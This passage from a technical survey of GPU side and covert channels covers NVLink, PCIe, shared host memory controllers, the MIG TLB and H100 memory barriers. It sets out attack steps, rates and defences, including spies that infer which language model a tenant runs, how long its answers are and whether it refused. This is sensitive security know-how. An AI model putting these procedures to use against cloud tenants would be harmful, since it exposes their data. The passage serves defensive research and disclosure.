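The other attack uses performance counters that record traffic on NVLink. Unlike the counts in the 2018 attacks, which covered only the spy's own kernels, these can show the victim's traffic directly. The spy doesn't have to send competing data, so the attack doesn't slow the victim down. An operator can close this leak by restricting access to the counters, but the timing leak remains.

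The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 18 scientific and machine-learning applications from their NVLink traffic, with F1 scores of up to 97.78 percent. Random guessing would score about 6 percent. They also tried to identify which 3D character a victim was rendering in Blender, a graphics program that can divide its work between GPUs. The best F1 score was 91.56 percent. This test was harder in one respect, because only the program's input changed.

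Of these papers, only *NVBleed* reports an experiment between virtual machines. The leak crossed from one virtual machine to another on Google Cloud, where the attack on Blender had F1 scores above 88 percent. The covert channel's speed and the scores for the 18 applications are separate results and shouldn't be read as measurements between two cloud customers.

The cloud result was unexpected because a spy in one virtual machine shouldn't have peer-to-peer access to the memory of another virtual machine's GPU. The cache attack needs this access, but the link attack evidently can work without it.

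### Older GPUs and newer ones

Dutta and colleagues carried out their complete attacks on the P100, a GPU from 2016, and repeated only the timing measurements on the V100, from 2017. They found the same four groups of access times on both, so the cache attack would probably work on the V100 too.

Dutta and colleagues' result on the V100 machine doesn't show what leaks through NVSwitch, a chip that connects many GPUs so that each can reach all the others without a direct link to every one. They call the machine a DGX-2, and NVIDIA's DGX-2 uses NVSwitch, but they write that theirs had the same arrangement of direct links as the DGX-1.

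Nobody seems to have published tests of these NVLink attacks on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs, such as the H100 and B200. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* gives two reasons why the cache attack may be harder on an H100. The system may block access to another GPU's memory in the H100's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data even from the cloud operator. The H100 also has a larger L2 cache, so a spy has more to fill and monitor.

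The first obstacle would stop the attack only where the operator uses that mode. The second would mostly slow the attack down. Dutta and colleagues recognised the six programs by monitoring an eighth of the P100's cache, and a spy on a larger GPU could also monitor only part of the cache. An attacker would still have to check whether newer GPUs cache remote data in the same place.

### When tenants share NVLink

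NVLink can leak information between customers only if it connects their GPUs. Many customers rent a whole server, so all the traffic on its links is their own. The risk arises when an operator divides a server's GPUs between customers, which NVIDIA's software supports. NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the program that controls NVSwitch, covers virtual machines with 16, eight, four, two or one GPU.

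Dutta and colleagues' spy has to reserve memory on the victim's GPU, so it needs permission to use that GPU. This is realistic on a university server where every user can see every GPU. Dutta and colleagues point out that cloud providers already offered multi-GPU machines in 2023, but a tenant whose container or virtual machine includes only its own GPUs normally can't reserve memory on another tenant's GPU.

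An operator who splits a server has several options, which differ in cost:

| Arrangement | NVLink between tenants | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant rents the whole server | None | The tenant pays for all the GPUs |
| Several tenants, NVLink off | None | GPUs exchange data over slower PCIe |
| Several tenants, NVLink on, no partitions | Open | No isolation on the link |
| Several tenants, NVSwitch partitions | Blocked by the switch | The operator has to set up the partitions |

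According to Armada, a company that sells software for setting up partitions, operators conventionally turn NVLink off when they divide a server. A tenant with several GPUs then loses the fast connection between them.

Partitions avoid this by letting GPUs communicate only within a group. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (2026) describes how VMware's vSphere, a widely used system for running virtual machines, relies on Fabric Manager to find and activate partitions on servers with NVSwitch. In the version that OpenNebula uses, a small service machine controls the switches, which aren't visible to the tenants' virtual machines.

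According to NVIDIA's *nvlink partition management*, the switches isolate the data paths, and tenants in different partitions never share an NVLink. Separate links would remove the congestion that the link attacks measure, and blocking access to other tenants' memory would stop the remote cache attack.

The cloud result in *NVBleed* is the researchers' best reply to NVIDIA, because it shows that giving tenants separate virtual machines didn't prevent the leak on the system they tested. It doesn't directly contradict NVIDIA, which describes partitions on switch-based systems. A fair test would put a spy and a victim in neighbouring partitions and look for delays inside the switch, where their traffic may still pass through the same chip. No such test seems to have been published.

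Dutta and colleagues also doubted that existing defences would help. When they wrote, MIG could not be enabled on multi-GPU systems, and they argued that even if it could, it wouldn't separate accesses coming from other GPUs. They considered restricting access to remote memory impractical, because large jobs need it. That is a good objection to a general ban, but a partition can allow remote access among one tenant's GPUs and block it between tenants.

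Operators still have to create the partitions. Newer systems can also connect GPUs in different servers over NVLink, and the default partition lets all the connected GPUs communicate, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. In Kubernetes, an administrator has to switch partitioning on, according to the project's *Fabric Manager partitioning*. NVIDIA advises customers to check whether they need partitions. It says that the job scheduler, together with IMEX, NVIDIA's service for sharing GPU memory between servers, often provides enough isolation. Those tools control who may use which memory, but they weren't designed to hide how busy a shared link is.

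## What leaks between GPUs that share only the host computer?

Two tenants can each have a whole GPU, with no NVLink between the GPUs, and still share the host computer. Their programs read data from the host's memory and write results back to it. A language model too big for its GPU may also keep some of its weights there. Traffic from the two GPUs can pass through several of the same points on its way to and from that memory.

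### The path from a GPU to host memory

Most GPUs connect to the host over PCIe. On a typical desktop, the GPU's PCIe link goes straight to the root complex, which connects PCIe devices to the CPU and its memory. Other devices may reach the root complex through a shared switch.

The GPU reads and writes host memory without the CPU copying each byte. This is called direct memory access (DMA). The operating system can normally move a program's memory pages or write them to disk, but doing so during a transfer would corrupt the data. The program or the driver therefore pins the pages first, which locks them in place.

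An input/output memory-management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses the GPU uses into physical ones and blocks access to memory the GPU isn't allowed to use. It caches translations in its own TLB. When a translation isn't cached, the IOMMU looks it up in several levels of tables, which is called a page-table walk. Those tables are in host memory too, so the memory controller, which operates the memory chips, handles these lookups as well as the data.

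| Part of the path | When two GPUs share it |
|---|---|
| PCIe link to the GPU's slot | Not normally, but virtual machines on one GPU share its link |
| PCIe switch | When both GPUs are behind the same switch |
| IOMMU's translation cache | When the same IOMMU serves both GPUs |
| Memory controller | When both GPUs use host memory behind the same controller |

### Contention on the PCIe link

*LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang, 2022) describes attacks that use the link between the host and the GPU. As in the timing attacks on NVLink, the spy repeatedly copies a small block of data and times each copy. Here, each copy moves 32 KB from the host to the GPU.

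PCIe is so fast that the spy first had to find a way to keep the link busy. When a program copies data from ordinary memory, NVIDIA's software first moves the data into a pinned buffer, and the link is idle while it does. On a Quadro RTX 6000, such copies used only 4.6 of the link's 15.8 GB per second. CUDA also lets programs pin their own memory, which removes the extra step and raised the rate to 12.2 GB per second. The spy could then reliably measure the delays that other programs caused.

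Side and colleagues used this effect to build a covert channel between two virtual machines that shared a GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software. The channel carried up to 90 kb/s, with an error rate they describe as considerably low. Time slicing didn't prevent it because, they report, virtual machines on the GPUs of that time took turns on the main processing engines but could use the copy engines without waiting. Dividing the GPU's cache and memory between tenants would not have helped either, since the link is outside both.

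The same measurement also worked as a side channel. A spy on the victim's computer used it to identify websites in browsers such as Chrome and Firefox with up to 95.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy reached 90.6 percent in Tor Browser, which hides a user's destinations from the network but still draws pages with the GPU. Both figures are the highest among several setups, so a typical attack would be somewhat less accurate.

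The spy and victim used the same GPU in these experiments. Another team, working at the same time, had exploited congestion between different devices behind one PCIe switch, such as a GPU and a network card. Side and colleagues consider that arrangement very uncommon because GPUs nearly always have dedicated lanes to the CPU. That is fair for a desktop with one graphics card, but a server with many GPUs may well put several behind one switch. Tenants whose GPUs have separate links avoid this contention, as long as their traffic doesn't meet further along.

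### Chips that combine a CPU and a GPU

In laptops and phones, the CPU and GPU are often on one chip and share its last-level cache. *Leaky Buddies* (2020) used this cache on Intel chips to create covert channels in both directions between CPU and GPU programs. It also included an early side-channel test in which a GPU program monitored CPU activity.

In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles on Apple's M1 by using an ordinary CPU program to spy on the GPU. They used Prime+Probe on the system-level cache, which the CPU and GPU share. Data that the GPU reads goes straight into this cache, but data that the CPU reads goes into the CPU's own caches first and moves to the shared one only when they overflow. The spy therefore has to overfill the CPU's 12 MB cache before it can fill a set in the shared one.

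A covert channel based on this method reached 62.5 kb/s, or 400 kb/s when the spy also used the GPU to fill the cache. Xu and colleagues then attacked two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, and recovered up to 94.8 percent of the prompts' keywords and up to 88.9 percent of the words or word pieces in the answers. They also attacked graph neural networks, which process data about connected things, such as people in a social network. They reconstructed about 90 percent of the connections across five datasets. These attacks revealed much more than the PCIe attacks because the spy could tell which cache sets the GPU had used.

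Grace Hopper's CPU and GPU are separate chips, but programs can use the memory of both as one address space. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that this can expose a tenant who isn't running anything on the GPU. Before the driver moves a page to the GPU, it must lock a program's memory map. CPU programs changing their memory allocations can delay the locking, and a spy used these delays to tell CPU benchmark programs apart.

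### Two GPUs on one memory controller

Data-centre GPUs on separate cards share host memory, although they don't share a cache with the CPU in this way. In November 2026, Song, Cao and colleagues described a leak between such GPUs in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Their main test machine had two RTX 6000 Ada cards with separate PCIe connections and IOMMUs, and no NVLink.

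The spy pins a buffer in host memory and reads it repeatedly from its own GPU. It times the reads with the GPU's clock, so it doesn't need performance counters. A read takes a little under 900 nanoseconds when the machine is idle, and longer when the other GPU is writing to memory behind the same controller.

The delay depends on the victim's footprint, which is the number of different memory pages it writes to. With traffic held at 4 GB per second, a victim that kept reusing a small region hardly affected the spy. When the victim spread the same traffic over a large region, the spy's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer. The delay grew with the footprint up to about 24 MB and then levelled off.

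The likely reason is the IOMMU's translation cache. With 4 KB pages, a victim that keeps writing to the same 1 MB needs only 256 translations, which may all fit in the cache. If it spreads its writes over 256 MB, it needs 65,536, and many will no longer be in the cache when it needs them again. The IOMMU then has to read its tables from host memory, and these extra reads compete with the spy's.

Song and colleagues summarised their measurements in a rough formula:

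delay ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint)

Here k is a constant, and f is close to zero for a small footprint and levels off for a large one. Faster writing therefore adds little delay if the victim reuses only a few pages. With an 8 MB footprint, each additional GB per second of writing added about 1 nanosecond of delay, compared with 3.8 nanoseconds at 128 MB.

### Locating the cause

To test this explanation, the researchers switched the IOMMU off and on again. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the spy's timings separated a busy victim from an idle one. The AUC is the probability that a random timing from the busy period is higher than one from the idle period, so 0.5 means the two periods are indistinguishable and 1 means their timings never overlap.

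With the IOMMU on, the AUC was between 0.87 and 1.00. Turning it off lowered the AUC to 0.57 and removed the delay, and turning it back on restored both. The two GPUs had separate translation caches, so they couldn't have been evicting each other's entries, and the contention had to be further along the path.

A second test, on a server with two CPU sockets, located the leak at the memory controller. The victim's activity added 336 nanoseconds to the spy's reads when both GPUs used memory behind the same controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different controllers. Swapping the sockets gave nearly the same result, so the victim had been active throughout.

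The evidence for the shared controller is very strong, but the evidence for page-table walks is weaker. Switching off the IOMMU also changes other things about a transfer, such as the addresses the GPU uses. The researchers could switch it off only on their own workstation, so the much larger delay on the two-socket server may have another cause. Page-table walks alone also don't explain why the leak appeared when the victim wrote to host memory but not when it read from it. The victim's reads changed the spy's timings by at most 3 nanoseconds, whatever the footprint, although the IOMMU has to translate addresses for reads too.

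### A very slow covert channel

In the covert channel, the sender writes to many pages to send a 1 and pauses to send a 0. At 20 bits per second, the receiver decoded a 512-bit message without errors, and three later messages had error rates of 1 to 2 percent. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at that rate would take about 13 seconds.

One message sent at 50 bits per second had an error rate of 0.5 percent, but at 100 bits per second the error rate rose to about 9 percent. By the capacity formula for covert channels, doubling the speed raises the useful rate only from about 48 to 56 bits per second. The sender's traffic limits the speed because it slows the receiver's measurements from about 800 to 340 per second, which leaves only about three measurements per bit at 100 bits per second.

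The PCIe channel between virtual machines was thousands of times faster, but it needed both programs on the same GPU.

### The length of an answer

The side-channel attacks targeted language models that kept part of their weights in host memory (offloading). Such a model constantly loads weights into the GPU and writes intermediate results back. The spy detects the writes and estimates the answer's length from how long they continue. The attacker learns how duration relates to length from one run of the model, then applies this to a newly started run.

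The researchers measured accuracy with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the attack ranks all the answers correctly by length. The correlation reached 0.99, and was at least 0.95 for each of five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. With SGLang, a second program for running models, it was 0.996.

These figures come from answers whose length the researchers had set. When answers ended naturally or at a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. On most models, the attack also sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim was. The channel does reveal the length of an answer, but a spy might learn as much by monitoring activity in a simpler way.

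The high correlations also leave out the runs in which the spy failed to separate one request from the next. On the three larger models, the attack worked in only six of nine fresh runs. Sometimes the spy's normal read time drifted and the spy missed requests, and sometimes it split one request into many. Requests a second or less apart merged into one. A busy service that handles several requests at once would defeat the attack in its current form.

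### Whether the model refused

Language models often refuse harmful requests in a sentence or two but answer harmless ones at length. Where this is true, the spy can guess from the duration whether the model refused, and so learn something about what the user asked.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% | None (one run) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82% | One of three |
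| Llama-3.1-8B | About 50%, the same as guessing | Two of three |
| Mistral-7B | No usable signal | Not applicable |

The best result comes from a single run of the smallest model, with 44 prompts. The attack failed on Mistral-7B because the model refused only two of 22 requests and answered the others at full length, so there was no difference in duration to detect. Llama's refusals were between 90 and 120 seconds shorter than its answers, but the attack failed because the spy couldn't separate the requests reliably.

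### When the leak disappears

Both attacks need the host's memory to be busy. On an otherwise idle machine, the spy detected none of 30 periods of activity. When the spy generated extra memory traffic itself, it detected all 30, but an operator could notice that traffic.

The researchers also tried to get a leak from a more realistic system. They ran a model with 7 billion parameters on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, together with LMCache, which moves the model's stored intermediate results to host memory. Across four setups, including one with 48 requests at a time, the AUC never exceeded 0.497, and the spy could not tell whether the model was running at all.

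The model wrote up to 8.47 GB per second, so its peak rate was not the problem, but it wrote in bursts of about 16 milliseconds and wrote nothing most of the time. In a test with artificial traffic, a steady 50 GB per second gave an AUC of 0.85, while bursts at the same speed, active only 16 percent of the time, gave 0.54. The bursts also carried much less data overall, so the test doesn't show whether the pauses or the lower average rate hid the victim. On this machine, nothing leaked below an average of about 2 GB per second.

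The vLLM test and the successful attacks ran on different servers, so they are hard to compare directly. Still, the results suggest that the main targets are models that constantly offload data, which run slowly. The SGLang victim produced only about three tokens per second, with or without the spy.

The basic leak worked between processes, containers and Unix users. Song and colleagues didn't repeat every attack across each of these boundaries, and they didn't test virtual machines. When they published, they planned to inform hardware and cloud vendors but did not report having done so.

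### Separate controllers or constant footprints

Song and colleagues tested two defences. The more convincing one places tenants on different memory controllers, which cut the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to almost nothing. The operator has to separate tenants' host memory as well as their GPUs. A server with two controllers can separate only two groups of tenants this way, and the researchers did not measure the effect on performance.

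The other defence, footprint flattening, has the victim write to extra pages so that its footprint is always the same. In the test, a spy tried to tell a small footprint from a large one, using a classifier retrained with the defence switched on. Its balanced accuracy fell from 96 percent to 70 percent with 64 MB of padding, and to 47 percent with 256 MB, which is no better than guessing.

Padding a model's footprint wouldn't necessarily hide the length of its answer, because the length attack depends on how long the writing lasts. To hide the length, the model would have to keep writing after the answer ended, which would use still more memory bandwidth.

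*ShareMMU* (2026) proposes an IOMMU that prevents side channels through a translation cache shared by several devices, with a system slowdown of about 2.8 percent. This would not address the leak on Song and colleagues' workstation, where the two GPUs already had separate translation caches.

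## What does Multi-Instance GPU separate, and what did its first version leave shared?

Song and colleagues almost removed a leak between two GPUs by giving them separate memory controllers in the host. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) applies the same idea inside a single GPU. MIG, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 in 2020, splits the chip into up to seven instances that run at the same time.

### How MIG divides an A100

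MIG builds instances from two kinds of slices (NVIDIA, 2025). A memory slice is about an eighth of the GPU's memory, with the corresponding L2 cache and memory controllers. An SM slice is about a seventh of the available SMs. Administrators choose from a fixed list of combinations. The table shows the main ones on the original A100, which has 40 GB of memory and 40 MB of L2 cache.

| Instance | Share of SMs | Memory | L2 cache | Copy engines | Video decoders |
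|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 1/7 | 5 GB | 5 MB | 1 | 0 |
| 2g.10gb | 2/7 | 10 GB | 10 MB | 2 | 1 |
| 3g.20gb | 3/7 | 20 GB | 20 MB | 3 | 2 |
| 4g.20gb | 4/7 | 20 GB | 20 MB | 4 | 2 |
| 7g.40gb | All | 40 GB | 40 MB | 7 | 5 |

Each instance also has its own ports on the crossbar, the on-chip network between the SMs and the L2 cache.

An administrator can divide a GPU instance further into "compute instances". Each compute instance has its own SMs but shares the GPU instance's memory and copy engines with the others, so two tenants who don't trust each other need separate GPU instances.

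MIG mode on the A100 has two restrictions that happen to block some attacks. Programs can't use graphics interfaces such as OpenGL and Vulkan, so a browser can't draw its pages on an instance. GPUs also can't access each other's memory directly, which blocks the remote-cache attack over NVLink.

### Speed and secrecy are different promises

When NVIDIA (2020) introduced the A100, it promised each instance "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". It explains this as a performance benefit, in that a program keeps its speed and its share of memory bandwidth even if programs in other instances overload their own caches and memory. NVIDIA also mentions "enhanced security", but doesn't say what someone using one instance could still find out about another.

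Performance isolation keeps a program from being noticeably slowed down by another program on the same GPU, while confidentiality keeps the other program from learning what it is doing. Partitioning usually helps with both, because contention causes both the slowdown and the leak. But a spy can still measure a delay far too small to bother a customer. Two cooperating programs can also send messages by deliberately overloading a shared component that ordinary programs rarely use, even though sharing it may barely slow those programs down.

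The partition works well against ordinary cache attacks. Prime+Probe requires the spy and the victim to compete for the same cache sets. A spy in the smallest instance can fill its 5 MB of L2 cache, but the GPU keeps the neighbour's data in other parts of the cache, so neither can push out the other's entries.

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) point out in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MIG also stops the older covert channels through the constant cache, the special function units and the on-chip network. These channels work only when both programs run in the same cluster of SMs, and MIG always assigns a whole cluster to one instance.

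### The TLB that MIG did not divide

NVIDIA listed the L2 cache, the crossbar ports and the memory controllers among the parts that MIG divides, but not the TLB. Zhang and colleagues tested whether MIG divided the TLB too.

The researchers first had to work out how the TLB was organised. They loaded an address translation into it, then changed the original entry in the GPU's page tables. If the next access went to the old location, the TLB still had its copy. If it went to the new location, the TLB had evicted its copy. Timing alone would have been less reliable, because on these GPUs a hit in one TLB level can take about as long as a hit in another. This preparation required changing the page tables directly, but the attack itself runs as an ordinary program.

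On the A100 and the smaller A30, the researchers found three levels of translation cache. Pairs of SMs share the first, each cluster shares the second, and all the SMs share the third. The researchers then repeated the tests inside MIG instances. The first two levels looked the same, as expected, because each lies within one cluster. The third would have been smaller if MIG divided it, but it was also unchanged. Further tests confirmed that programs in separate instances could push out each other's translations.

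Sharing the third-level TLB has little effect on ordinary programs. The second-level TLB in a single cluster can cover 64 GB of memory, more than any instance on a divided A100 had, so most programs hardly need the third level after startup. NVIDIA could leave it undivided and still largely keep its promise about speed.

### A message between two instances

Two cooperating programs can make themselves use the third level by reading pages whose translations all compete for the same set. This level has two halves, each with a small overflow buffer that holds eight recently evicted translations. The covert channel uses these buffers:

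1. For each half, the receiver chooses 11 pages whose translations belong to one set. The set has room for only eight, so the other three are in the buffer.
2. The receiver reads the pages in a fixed order. The translation it needs next is always in the buffer, so each read takes between 600 and 850 clock cycles.
3. To send a 0, the sender reads 11 of its own pages that belong to the first half, which clears that half's buffer. To send a 1, it does the same with the second half.
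4. The receiver's next reads in that half take more than 1,250 cycles, because the GPU has to look up the translations in its page tables.

The two programs don't have to agree on a set, because each buffer holds translations from only one set at a time and discards them when a translation from another set arrives. Both 0s and 1s produce a delay, so the receiver can tell a 0 from a pause.

Zhang and colleagues tested the channel on their own A30 and on an A100 at Puzl Cloud, a company that rented out MIG instances. They registered several accounts and got three tenants onto the same GPU. The sender and receiver each had a quarter of it, and the third tenant had half.

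| Test | Rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own A30 | 31.47 kb/s | 0.21% |
| Puzl Cloud, no other programs running | 31.36 kb/s | 0.23% |
| Puzl Cloud, third tenant training a neural network | 31.30 kb/s | 0.22% |
| Puzl Cloud, sender's tenant training a neural network | 25.42 kb/s | 0.47% |

The third tenant's work barely affected the channel because it rarely used the shared TLB. Training in the sender's own instance slowed the channel because it and the sender had to take turns.

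The error rates count missing and extra bits as well as wrong ones. Most errors came from long runs of the same bit, which the receiver sometimes miscounted. Adding a pause after each bit removed the errors on the A30, at up to 18.04 kb/s.

Like the NVLink channels, this one is fast enough for passwords and keys but slow for whole models. Sending a model with a billion two-byte parameters would take almost six days at the full cloud rate.

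The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had sent no update by the time the researchers published. Dividing the TLB requires new hardware, so the researchers also built a software defence for existing GPUs. A program in a spare instance monitors the buffers and floods them when it detects suspicious activity. This disrupted the channel without slowing the other tenants, but it takes up an instance the operator could otherwise rent out.

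### What the shared TLB revealed about a victim

Zhang and colleagues also tried a side channel, which they describe as preliminary. The victim trained an image classifier in one instance of the A30, while a spy in another used Prime+Probe on the third-level TLB to try to identify which of six machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the victim was using.

The researchers recorded the first 30 seconds of training, when each framework loads the model and data in its own way. With 100 recordings per framework, their classifier identified the framework correctly every time, while guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. It was also always correct when the victim switched to a model or dataset that was not in the recordings used to train the classifier.

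Cloud customers often use ready-made software packages, so an attacker might be able to infer from this which package the victim had started. Learning the layers of the victim's model would probably be much harder, because an ordinary program rarely uses the third-level TLB after startup.

No later study seems to have inferred more about a victim through the TLB that MIG instances share. Jin, Guo and Zhang recovered much more through a GPU's TLB, but their virtual machines took turns using the whole chip instead of running in separate MIG instances.

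### Memory clocks, video engines and the PCIe link

Programs may also share parts of a GPU outside its SMs and caches. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues built covert channels through five of these parts. Four of the channels use an NVIDIA monitoring library that any user can query. The receiver reads the memory's clock speed or how busy an engine is, much as the 2018 spy read the amount of free memory.

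| Shared part | Rate under MPS | Across MIG instances |
|---|---|---|
| Memory clock | 0.5 bits per second | Not tested |
| Video encoder | 0.5 bits per second | Not tested; the A100 and H100 have no video encoder |
| Video decoder | 2 bits per second | Not tested; MIG assigns decoders to instances |
| JPEG image decoder | 2 bits per second | Not tested; only one A100 instance can have it |
| PCIe link | Not reported | 6.8 kb/s, with 3.3% errors |

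The memory channel works because the GPU lowers its memory's clock speed to save power. On an RTX 3080, the memory ran at 405 MHz when the GPU was idle and at 9,251 MHz when a program ran a kernel, even an empty one. The sender encoded a number in how long the clock stayed fast. Dividing the memory between tenants wouldn't necessarily stop the channel if all of the memory still ran on one clock. But the RTX 3080 doesn't support MIG, so the experiment couldn't test whether the channel would work between instances.

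The video decoder also worked as a side channel. Miao and colleagues recorded how busy it was while a victim visited 40 websites with autoplaying videos. A classifier identified the site 89.17 percent of the time, and 98.3 percent when it also used the free-memory readings from the 2018 attack. They read the decoder's usage only five times per second, so a mild limit on how often programs can query the GPU would not help much.

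The JPEG decoder's activity revealed information about a neural network during training. A larger network takes longer to process each batch of images, so it needs new images less often and the decoder is less busy. Miao and colleagues recorded clear differences in decoder activity between four image classifiers on an A100, but did not report how accurately the classifiers could be identified.

The video and JPEG decoders are much less of a concern under MIG. On the A100, the smallest standard instance has no video decoder, and larger instances have their own. The GPU's single JPEG decoder can belong to only one instance at a time.

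Each instance has its own copy engine, but all the engines send their data over one shared PCIe link. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven instances and timed a copy from the host to one of them. The copy took longer with each additional instance that was copying data.

They then used this delay to send messages between instances. The sender copied 2 MB to send a 1 and paused to send a 0, while the receiver repeatedly timed copies of 16 KB. The channel's rate was 6.8 kb/s, or about 5.4 kb/s after correcting for errors with the capacity formula. Side and colleagues had already built a faster PCIe channel between virtual machines without MIG.

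A spy could also identify which of 12 language models a neighbour was running with 93.75 percent accuracy, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. The spy read the amount of PCIe traffic from the monitoring library every 20 milliseconds instead of measuring delays. Blocking that query would stop this version of the attack, but not the covert channel.

The victim also offloaded its model's weights to host memory. The models included BERT and GPT-2, which are small enough to fit in a MIG instance, so a real customer would have little reason to offload them. A model that stays in GPU memory sends much less data over PCIe and should be harder to identify.

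NVIDIA promises that MIG provides separate paths through the GPU's memory system but doesn't promise the same for the link to the host, so this leak doesn't contradict its description of MIG. A customer who reads "isolated" as "private" could easily miss that limit. Miao and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA confirmed that it had received them.

### What NVIDIA changed in Hopper

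The H100, the first GPU of the Hopper generation, came with what NVIDIA calls "Second-Generation Secure MIG". According to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip, each instance has about three times the computing power of an A100 instance and nearly twice the memory bandwidth.

The main security addition is confidential computing for individual instances. The hardware encrypts data traveling between the CPU and GPU, and firewalls on the chip block each instance from accessing the others' memory. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but doesn't by itself hide when it happens or how long it takes.

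The H100 also has eight video decoders instead of five, and eight separate JPEG decoders instead of one shared unit, so every instance can have at least one of each.

Each instance now also has its own performance monitors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that because the monitors are separate, a defence that relies on them is unlikely to detect an attacker in another instance.

NVIDIA does not mention the TLB in its account of these changes to MIG, although it told Jin and colleagues that newer designs would isolate the TLB better. NVIDIA's current product page describes MIG instances on Hopper and its successors, Blackwell and Rubin, as "fully isolated". Gu and colleagues have since found that activity in one instance can still affect the timing of memory reads in another.

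## Do newer GPUs with Multi-Instance GPU keep tenants apart?

Gu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the H100 because NVIDIA makes a stronger claim about MIG on that chip than it did on the A100. NVIDIA designed the H100's second-generation MIG so that confidential computing could protect a single instance instead of a whole GPU, allowing several customers to each have a protected instance on the same chip.

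According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing for the H100 presents both cache attacks and the TLB side channel as solved problems. Gu and colleagues tested the claim about the cache but don't report testing the one about the TLB.

### Confidential computing still needs a whole GPU

NVIDIA's technical documents suggest that customers cannot yet combine MIG with confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for confidential containers, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, but only in arrangements that give a virtual machine one or more whole GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the operator must also put every GPU on the host into confidential mode. The modes that NVIDIA lists for its 580 driver also involve whole GPUs. On its product page, however, NVIDIA writes that MIG on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolates each instance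 "with confidential computing", which suggests that customers can already combine the two.

In an undated reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, someone wrote that the combination "is not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user pointed out that NVIDIA's first white paper had included several tenants on one GPU as a use case, and that the newer one seemed to have dropped it. Another person replied that the hardware might still support it, but that they hadn't tried it.

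Gu and colleagues also report that they tested MIG without confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver. It is hard to say how much the confidential mode would have changed the results. It disables all performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks, but the attack in *Behind Bars* only needs a clock.

### A barrier that reaches every instance

Gu and colleagues first confirmed that MIG divides the L2 cache as NVIDIA describes. A program in one instance pushed nothing out of another instance's part of the cache, however much it read and wrote. They found one exception. When a program closes its GPU context, usually as it exits, the GPU empties the L2 cache of every instance. They thought this would be difficult to exploit because most programs close their context only once.

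To look for subtler effects, they ran a kernel that only counted upwards in one GPU instance and recorded its L2 requests with NVIDIA's profiler. The profiler reported about 2,000 requests when the neighbouring instance was idle. When a program in that instance launched kernels continuously, the number rose to about 43,000, although the counting kernel hadn't changed. The H100 has separate performance monitors for each instance, but they evidently still recorded events caused by a neighbour.

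Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers. A GPU doesn't always carry out memory operations in the order the program lists them. Suppose a thread writes a result and then sets a flag to signal that the result is ready. If the flag arrives first, another thread may read an old result. A barrier between the two writes prevents this by making the thread wait until the first write has finished. Some barriers apply only within a block of threads, while others apply to the whole GPU or system.

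To test whether barriers alone could explain the numbers, the researchers wrote a kernel that issued only barriers. Barriers for a single block had no effect on the other instance, but GPU-wide barriers raised the profiler's barrier count there from under 1,000 to as many as 194,000. The researchers concluded that launching a kernel very likely triggers GPU-wide barriers, which the hardware carries out in every part of the L2 cache, including the parts that belong to other tenants. Copying, clearing and freeing GPU memory had a similar effect.

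A spy can't count on having the profiler, which normally needs special rights, so the researchers looked for a delay instead. Kernel launches in one instance slowed memory reads in another by 0.6 percent on average, but only when the spy issued thousands of reads at once. Single measurements of ordinary reads also varied too much to be useful. A less common read instruction, which seems to follow stricter ordering rules, worked better. Its delay was only slightly larger, at 0.7 percent, but its timing was much steadier.

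These reads took nearly 1,600 clock cycles, so the spy detected a difference of about 11 cycles, far too small for a customer to notice.

The delay grows when the victim launches kernels more often, but it doesn't depend on how many threads each kernel has. The spy learns how often the victim launches kernels, but not what the kernels do or which memory they use.

In the covert channel, the sender launches kernels repeatedly to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. Its capacity, after correction for errors, peaked at 1.57 kb/s. The TLB channel on the A30 was about 20 times faster, but even at 1.57 kb/s, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a fifth of a second. Other tenants' kernel launches disturb the channel because the receiver can't distinguish the sender's barriers from theirs. With two more programs running, each launching 3,000 kernels per second, capacity fell to 0.77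 kb/s.

### Naming the model and counting its words

Gu and colleagues used a victim's kernel launches to identify which of 20 language models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, it was running. They took a reading every 0.2 milliseconds for three seconds, and their classifier achieved an F1 score of 94.28 percent. It did about equally well on models that write text and models that translate or summarise it.

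All the traces came from the same H100, and the victim always ran one of the 20 models. The experiment shows that an attacker in another partition can observe launch patterns clearly enough to distinguish known models, but not how well a classifier would work on a different server.

The spy could also measure the length of an answer by timing the decode stage. In a test with GPT-Neo 1.3B and answers of 30 to 100 tokens, it found the exact number of tokens 97.4 percent of the time, compared with about 1.4 percent for guessing. Each token took the model more than 50 milliseconds, long enough for the spy to take many readings, which helps explain the precision.

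Prompt length is harder to estimate on some models. Llama-3.2 1B, for example, finishes prefill so quickly that the spy has very little to measure.

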